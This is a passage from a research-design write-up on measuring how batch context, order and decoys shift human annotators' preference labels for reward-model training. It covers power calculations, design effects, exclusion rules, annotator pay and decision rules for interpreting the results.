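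Pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score, hardly changed when few labels were swapped. It fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 with 20%, 4.5 with 30% and 17.4 with 50%.

A halved margin is less alarming than it sounds. If annotators would choose a response with probability p, and the experimenter swaps a share s of the labels, the data show that response as chosen with probability

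s + (1 − 2s)p.

Swapping a share s of the labels moves every probability towards 50%, but the better response stays ahead as long as s is below 50%. For close pairs, the log-odds are multiplied by about 1 − 2s, so the margin should halve when 25% of labels are swapped, even if the model still ranks every pair correctly. In practice, one model's margin shrank by more than half and the other's by less. More worryingly, with 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model disagreed with the one trained on clean labels on 11% of test pairs, though two models trained on clean labels would probably disagree on some pairs too.

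Random swaps only approximate context effects, partly because context mostly changes close calls, whereas random swaps affect clear and close pairs equally often. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) similarly notes that complex or ambiguous prompts attract more disagreement in preference data generally. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the smaller model's preferences changed in 40% of test pairs, nearly as many as when half of all labels were swapped at random (44%). Reversing the 30% with the largest margins changed only 23%. But Wu reversed all of the close pairs, and a context effect that made their labels random would reverse only about half.

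Context effects can also push many labels in the same direction. If the newest chatbot's responses always share a batch, contrast will lower many of their scores, and the reward model may learn to penalize their style. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that such a shift can remain after averaging even if annotators' states are uncorrelated.

Context usually moves a score by one point and seldom reverses a strong preference. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) therefore tests reward models with two kinds of artificial noise, one that shifts a label by one level and one that replaces it with a random label. The second kind harms a model's performance much more.

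To compare flip rates with Wu's swaps, suppose that every label has the same probability r of differing from the one the annotator would usually give. The flip rate is then F = 2r(1 − r), as before, so (1 − 2r)² = 1 − 2F. If the flip rate rises from 15% to 20%, the equivalent rate of extra random swaps satisfies

1 − 2s = √(0.60/0.70) = 0.926,

so s is 3.7%. Judging by Wu's results, random swaps at this rate would cost well under a point of accuracy. Because context effects concentrate on close calls and may share a direction, a difference of five percentage points still seems a sensible smallest effect to look for. A company that uses labels only to compare average scores could tolerate more.

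### Who labels what

The rating study has two rounds, two weeks apart. A separate group of annotators does the decoy test.

| Part | Annotators | What each of them sees | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, ordinary batches | 120 | Batches A to F, with 20 responses each | 14,400 |
| Round 1, anchor batch | The same 120 | Batch G, with 15 new responses and 5 anchor items | 2,400 |
| Round 2, same-context repeats | The 90 expected to return | One of batches A to F, unchanged | 1,800 |
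| Round 2, changed-context repeats | The same 90 | 20 responses from the other five batches, rearranged | 1,800 |
| Round 2, anchor batch | The same 90 | Batch H, with 15 new responses and 5 different anchor items | 1,800 |
| Decoy test | 100 others | 30 comparison sets, 9 of them test sets | 3,000 |

The assignment works as follows.

1. As before, the experimenter uses a separate panel's scores to divide 600 responses into weak, middling and strong. She also chooses ten anchor items that cover the scale and splits them into two sets of similar quality.
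2. For each annotator, she draws 50 responses from each of the three groups. She shuffles these 150 and cuts them into batches A to F and the ordinary parts of G and H.
3. A coin toss decides which anchor set goes into G. The other goes into H, and the anchors' slots are random.
4. A lottery picks one of batches A to F to return unchanged. The other five supply the rearranged batch in rotation, so that slot 1 comes from the first, slot 2 from the second, slot 6 from the first again, and so on. Every response keeps its slot but has a new predecessor and 16 new neighbours out of 19.
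5. The order of the batches in each round is random.
6. In the decoy test, each annotator gets nine of 30 test prompts, three as a pair, three with a decoy for A and three with a decoy for B. The other 21 sets are ordinary ones with two or three responses. The positions of the responses rotate.

The computer makes the whole assignment before anybody labels anything, so early results cannot influence it. It also stores these fields:

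| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| A permanent code for each annotator | Separating severity from context |
| Planned assignment and random seed | Repeating the lottery in a randomisation test |
| Batch, full list of items in order, and slot | Estimating the effects of neighbours and order |
| Every label, including labels the annotator later changed | Calculating flips |
| Times at which each item appeared and each label arrived, with breaks | Estimating drift and fatigue |
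| Other labelling work done that day | Checking for influences from outside the batch |
| Exact text shown, panel score, and hidden codes for anchors and decoys | Analysing the designs separately |
| Last item seen by anyone who stops | Studying dropout |

### How the designs get in each other's way

Adding anchors and repeats changes the batches under study. If every batch of 20 contained five anchors, the average quality of a response's neighbours would vary less between batches. Its standard deviation would fall from about 0.23 to 0.20 points, and the company would need about a third more batches to estimate the neighbours' effect as precisely. The anchors therefore stay in G and H. Each anchor gets scores in both rounds, so the company can detect a shift in the scale between them. Nobody sees an anchor twice, so memory of an anchor can't affect its scores.

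Repeats would also distort the ordinary batches, because an annotator who recognises a response may pay less attention to it and to the responses that follow. Round 2 therefore supplies only the flip rates and anchor scores, and the estimates of carryover, drift and neighbour effects come from batches A to F in round 1. Both repeat batches contain only old responses, so they are equally familiar at first sight. The replayed batch may still be easier to remember, so round 2 ends with a recognition test.

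*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) shows why it helps to separate such changes. Its annotators judged pairs of responses again after a long delay, with the order of each pair reversed. Their judgments were highly stable, so neither the delay nor the reversal can have mattered much. If the judgments had been unstable, the study could not have distinguished annotator inconsistency from an order effect, because it had no repeats in the original order.

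The same study included pairs of identical responses to catch inattentive annotators. Annotators who notice such pairs, or obvious decoys, may realize that the task is a test. Hauser and Schwarz, in *It's a Trap! Instructional Manipulation Checks Prompt Systematic Thinking on "Tricky" Tasks*, argue that trick questions teach people to look for tricks in later questions. Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues (2016), in *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate Survey Context Effects*, found that this extra caution did not weaken context effects in surveys. The danger from decoys may therefore be modest, and using different people for the decoy test easily keeps it out of the rating study. Within the decoy test, the 21 ordinary sets make the decoys less conspicuous.

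### How many repeats

Suppose that 15% of same-context repeats and 20% of changed-context repeats cross the line between 3 and 4. For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of independent repeats needed in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 0.05² ≈ 900.

Repeats from one person are not independent, because some people waver more than others. The *design effect* is the factor by which this dependence increases the required sample. If each annotator supplies 20 repeats, all of one kind, and flips by the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. The company then needs about 1,760 repeats per arm.

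| Same-context flip rate | Changed-context flip rate | Independent repeats per arm | With a design effect of 1.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 18% | 2,400 | 4,680 |
| 15% | 20% | 900 | 1,760 |
| 15% | 25% | 250 | 480 |
| 30% | 35% | 1,370 | 2,680 |

The last row may be closer to reality for pairwise choices, given the flip rate of 32% in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

Giving each annotator both kinds of repeat greatly reduces the number of repeats needed. *Design effect in multicenter studies* (Vierron and Giraudeau, 2009) derives a formula for the design effect in medical trials with many hospitals, 1 + (S − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation within a hospital and S measures how unevenly the two treatments are spread over the hospitals. If each hospital uses only one treatment, S equals the number of patients per hospital. If every hospital splits its patients equally, S is 0 and the design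 effect is 1 − ρ. Treating each annotator as a hospital with an equal split and ρ = 0.05 gives a design effect of 0.95, or about 860 repeats per arm. The design effect is below 1 because an annotator who wavers a lot does so in both arms.

This is too optimistic for the company, whose annotators see each kind of repeat in a single batch. If Maria is distracted during the replayed batch, all 20 of its labels suffer, and comparing them with her other batch does not cancel the effect. If the whole correlation of 0.05 arises within batches, the design effect is 1.95 again. If half of it does, the design effect is 1.45. The split isn't known in advance, so it is safer to plan for 1.95. Ninety returning annotators supply 1,800 repeats per arm, which gives 81% power if the design effect is 1.95 and 91% if it is 1.45.

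### When labels are not the effective sample

The number of independently assigned units matters more than the number of labels. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) recommends adjusting standard errors if the researcher sampled whole groups or assigned whole groups to a treatment. In the rating study, responses in the same batch have nearly the same neighbours, so the batch is the relevant unit for the effect of neighbour quality, but not for the effect of the previous response, which changes with every slot.

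The table shows the smallest effects the study can detect with 80% power, assuming that labels vary by 0.8 points around their expected value and that an annotator's generosity varies by 0.3 points between batches.

| Contrast | Effective sample | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Changed-context minus same-context flip rate | 90 batches per arm | 5 percentage points |
| Effect of the previous response's quality (γ) | 13,680 labels | 0.02 points per point of quality |
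| Effect of the neighbours' mean quality (β) | 720 batches | 0.16 points per point of quality |
| Shift in anchor scores between rounds | 90 annotators | 0.2 points |
| Log-odds of A over B, decoy for A against decoy for B | 30 prompts, with 300 choices per arm | 0.54 |

An analyst who treated all 14,400 labels as independent would expect to detect a β of 0.08, half the true figure.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, show how serious this mistake can be. They resampled real labels to find out how many it takes to tell a good model from a slightly worse one. For toxicity ratings collected in batches of 20, 500 labels seemed enough on most measures when they resampled each comment's raters separately. When they resampled whole batches and their raters, they needed 1,000 to 2,500. These twofold to fivefold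 increases are rough because they tested no sample sizes between 500 and 1,000 or between 1,000 and 2,500.

The number of items can also limit power. *Power contours* (2019) explains that if the effect varies from item to item, adding participants raises power only up to a certain level. In the decoy test, suppose the effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds. With 30 prompts, the study could not reliably detect an average effect below 0.26, even with unlimited annotators. *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power in the on-line study of language* (2024) gives a similar example from psychological research on word production. For one effect, 45 participants were enough with 90 items, but with 20 items even 96 participants left the power below 60%. If the company can afford more choices in the decoy test, it should collect them on new prompts.

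### Checking the power by simulation

Formulas like these ignore some features of the study, such as responses that several annotators share. Kumle, Võ and Draschkow (2021), in *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models*, recommend simulating the experiment instead. For the flip rates, the experimenter could run the simulation as follows.

1. Give every response, annotator and context an invented effect. On a latent scale with a total variance of 1 and the acceptance line at the median, a context variance of 0.08 and a noise variance of 0.11 produce flip rates of about 20% and 15%.
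2. Run the real assignment program, generate both rounds of scores, and remove 30 annotators before round 2.
3. Analyse the invented scores exactly as planned for the real ones.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and count the significant results. Their share is the estimated power.
5. Set the context variance to zero and start again. About 5% of the results should now be significant, and a much higher share means that the analysis is wrong.

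The values assumed in the simulation should come from a pilot or an earlier study. Published effects tend to be too large, so Kumle and colleagues suggest also running the simulation with smaller ones. They advise against calculating power from the study's own results, because that adds no information beyond the p-value. For simpler designs, *Precise Asymptotics for Linear Mixed Models with Crossed Random Effects* (2024) gives a formula that replaces the simulation. In its example, the formula predicted 90% power, and simulated studies achieved 88% to 90%.

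### Fixing the analysis in advance

Before round 1, the company writes down which tests count and their order. It tests the flip rate first at the 5% level, then γ only if the flip rate result is significant, and then β only if the γ result is significant. This fixed order avoids the larger sample needed if the company treated all three tests as equally important. In that case, a standard correction for three tests (Holm's) would require the smallest p-value to be below 0.0167, and keeping 80% power for the flip rate at that level would take about 2,350 repeats per arm. The decoy test has its own 5% level because it informs a different decision. Everything else, including drift and differences between kinds of response, is exploratory.

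Neither the annotators nor the staff who answer their questions should know which responses are repeats, anchors or decoys. The analyst sees the arms only as X and Y until the exclusions are final. Interim results can also influence annotators who hear about them. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, annotators labelled the second half of the items after the researchers had analysed the first. The researchers checked for this influence by analysing each half separately, but finishing all the labelling before the analysis is easier.

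Exclusions are a common way to ruin a randomised comparison. In *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) warn against removing observations based on anything the treatment could have affected. Suppose the company deletes every label given in under five seconds. If people read familiar batches faster, the rule removes more hasty labels from the replayed batch, which then looks more consistent than it was. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of its 972 main judgments for failed attention checks and similar reasons. Uneven exclusions on that scale could easily create or hide a five-point difference. The company should therefore screen annotators with a practice batch before randomisation and keep everyone who passes. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent annotators can change majority verdicts, so the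 company should report any analysis with later exclusions separately.

People who quit can cause the same problem. *Systems Perspective of Amazon Mechanical Turk for Organizational Research* describes dropout that differs by condition as a real threat to online experiments, and recommends running a pilot to check for it. Here, somebody who never returns for round 2 is missing from both arms, so the comparison is still fair among those who remain. Somebody who quits during round 2 may be missing from only one arm, but because the batches are in random order, either arm is equally likely to be affected unless one kind of batch drives people away. A loss of 25% may be optimistic, since 14 of 30 people failed to finish the two-week retest by Abercrombie and colleagues. If only 60 of the 120 returned, the study could still detect a difference of about six points.

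### Treating annotators fairly

Annotators should know before they agree to take part that the study examines how presentation affects ratings, that it has two rounds, and that some of the material may be offensive. They don't need to know which items return. Wu paid participants whether or not they noticed the swapped responses, explained the swaps in writing afterwards and let people withdraw their data. The company should do the same and also correct the false claims in the decoys, because some annotators will have believed them.

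Annotators should not lose pay or future work for inconsistent labels, because the study is meant to measure that inconsistency. Paying for both rounds also makes people more likely to return. At 45 seconds per rating, the whole job takes each annotator two and a half hours. At the $14 an hour that *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* paid, and with an hour for each person in the decoy test, wages come to about $5,300, plus the cost of the panel, so underpaying people would save little.

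### From results to a decision

The flip rates alone seldom identify a cause, so the company should read them together with the other contrasts.

| Result | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| More flips in new contexts, and γ differs from zero | Carryover from the previous response | Give each annotator a separate random order |
| More flips in new contexts, but β and γ are near zero | Effects that differ in direction between responses or annotators, or depend on rank | Estimate effects by quality group and annotator, and average labels over several contexts |
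| Many flips in both arms, at similar rates | Ordinary wavering or unclear guidelines | Clarify the guidelines and collect more labels per response |
| Similar flip rates, but a clear β or γ | Small shifts that seldom cross the line between 3 and 4 | Correct the scores if the reward model trains on all five levels |
| More flips in new contexts, and annotators recognise the replayed batch better | Memory may have made the replayed batch look consistent | Repeat the comparison after a longer delay |
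| Anchor scores change between rounds | Annotators have become stricter or more generous | Adjust for the shift before comparing scores from different months |
| Decoys change choices, but ratings are stable | An effect of comparing responses side by side | Show two responses at a time, or rate them singly |

With 90 returning annotators, the 95% interval for the difference in flip rates extends about 3.5 points on either side of the estimate. If the estimate is 1 point, the interval is −2.5 to 4.5, which excludes the five-point effect, so the company can leave its batches as they are. If the estimate is 9 points, the interval is 5.5 to 12.5, and the company should change its batches. If the estimate is 3 points, the interval is −0.5 to 6.5, which includes both zero and five points, so the result is inconclusive.

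In that last case, the choice depends on what each remedy costs. Shuffling the batches separately for every annotator takes only a small software change, so the company may as well do it without further evidence. Collecting twice as many labels per response would double its wage bill, so it should run a larger study before doing that.
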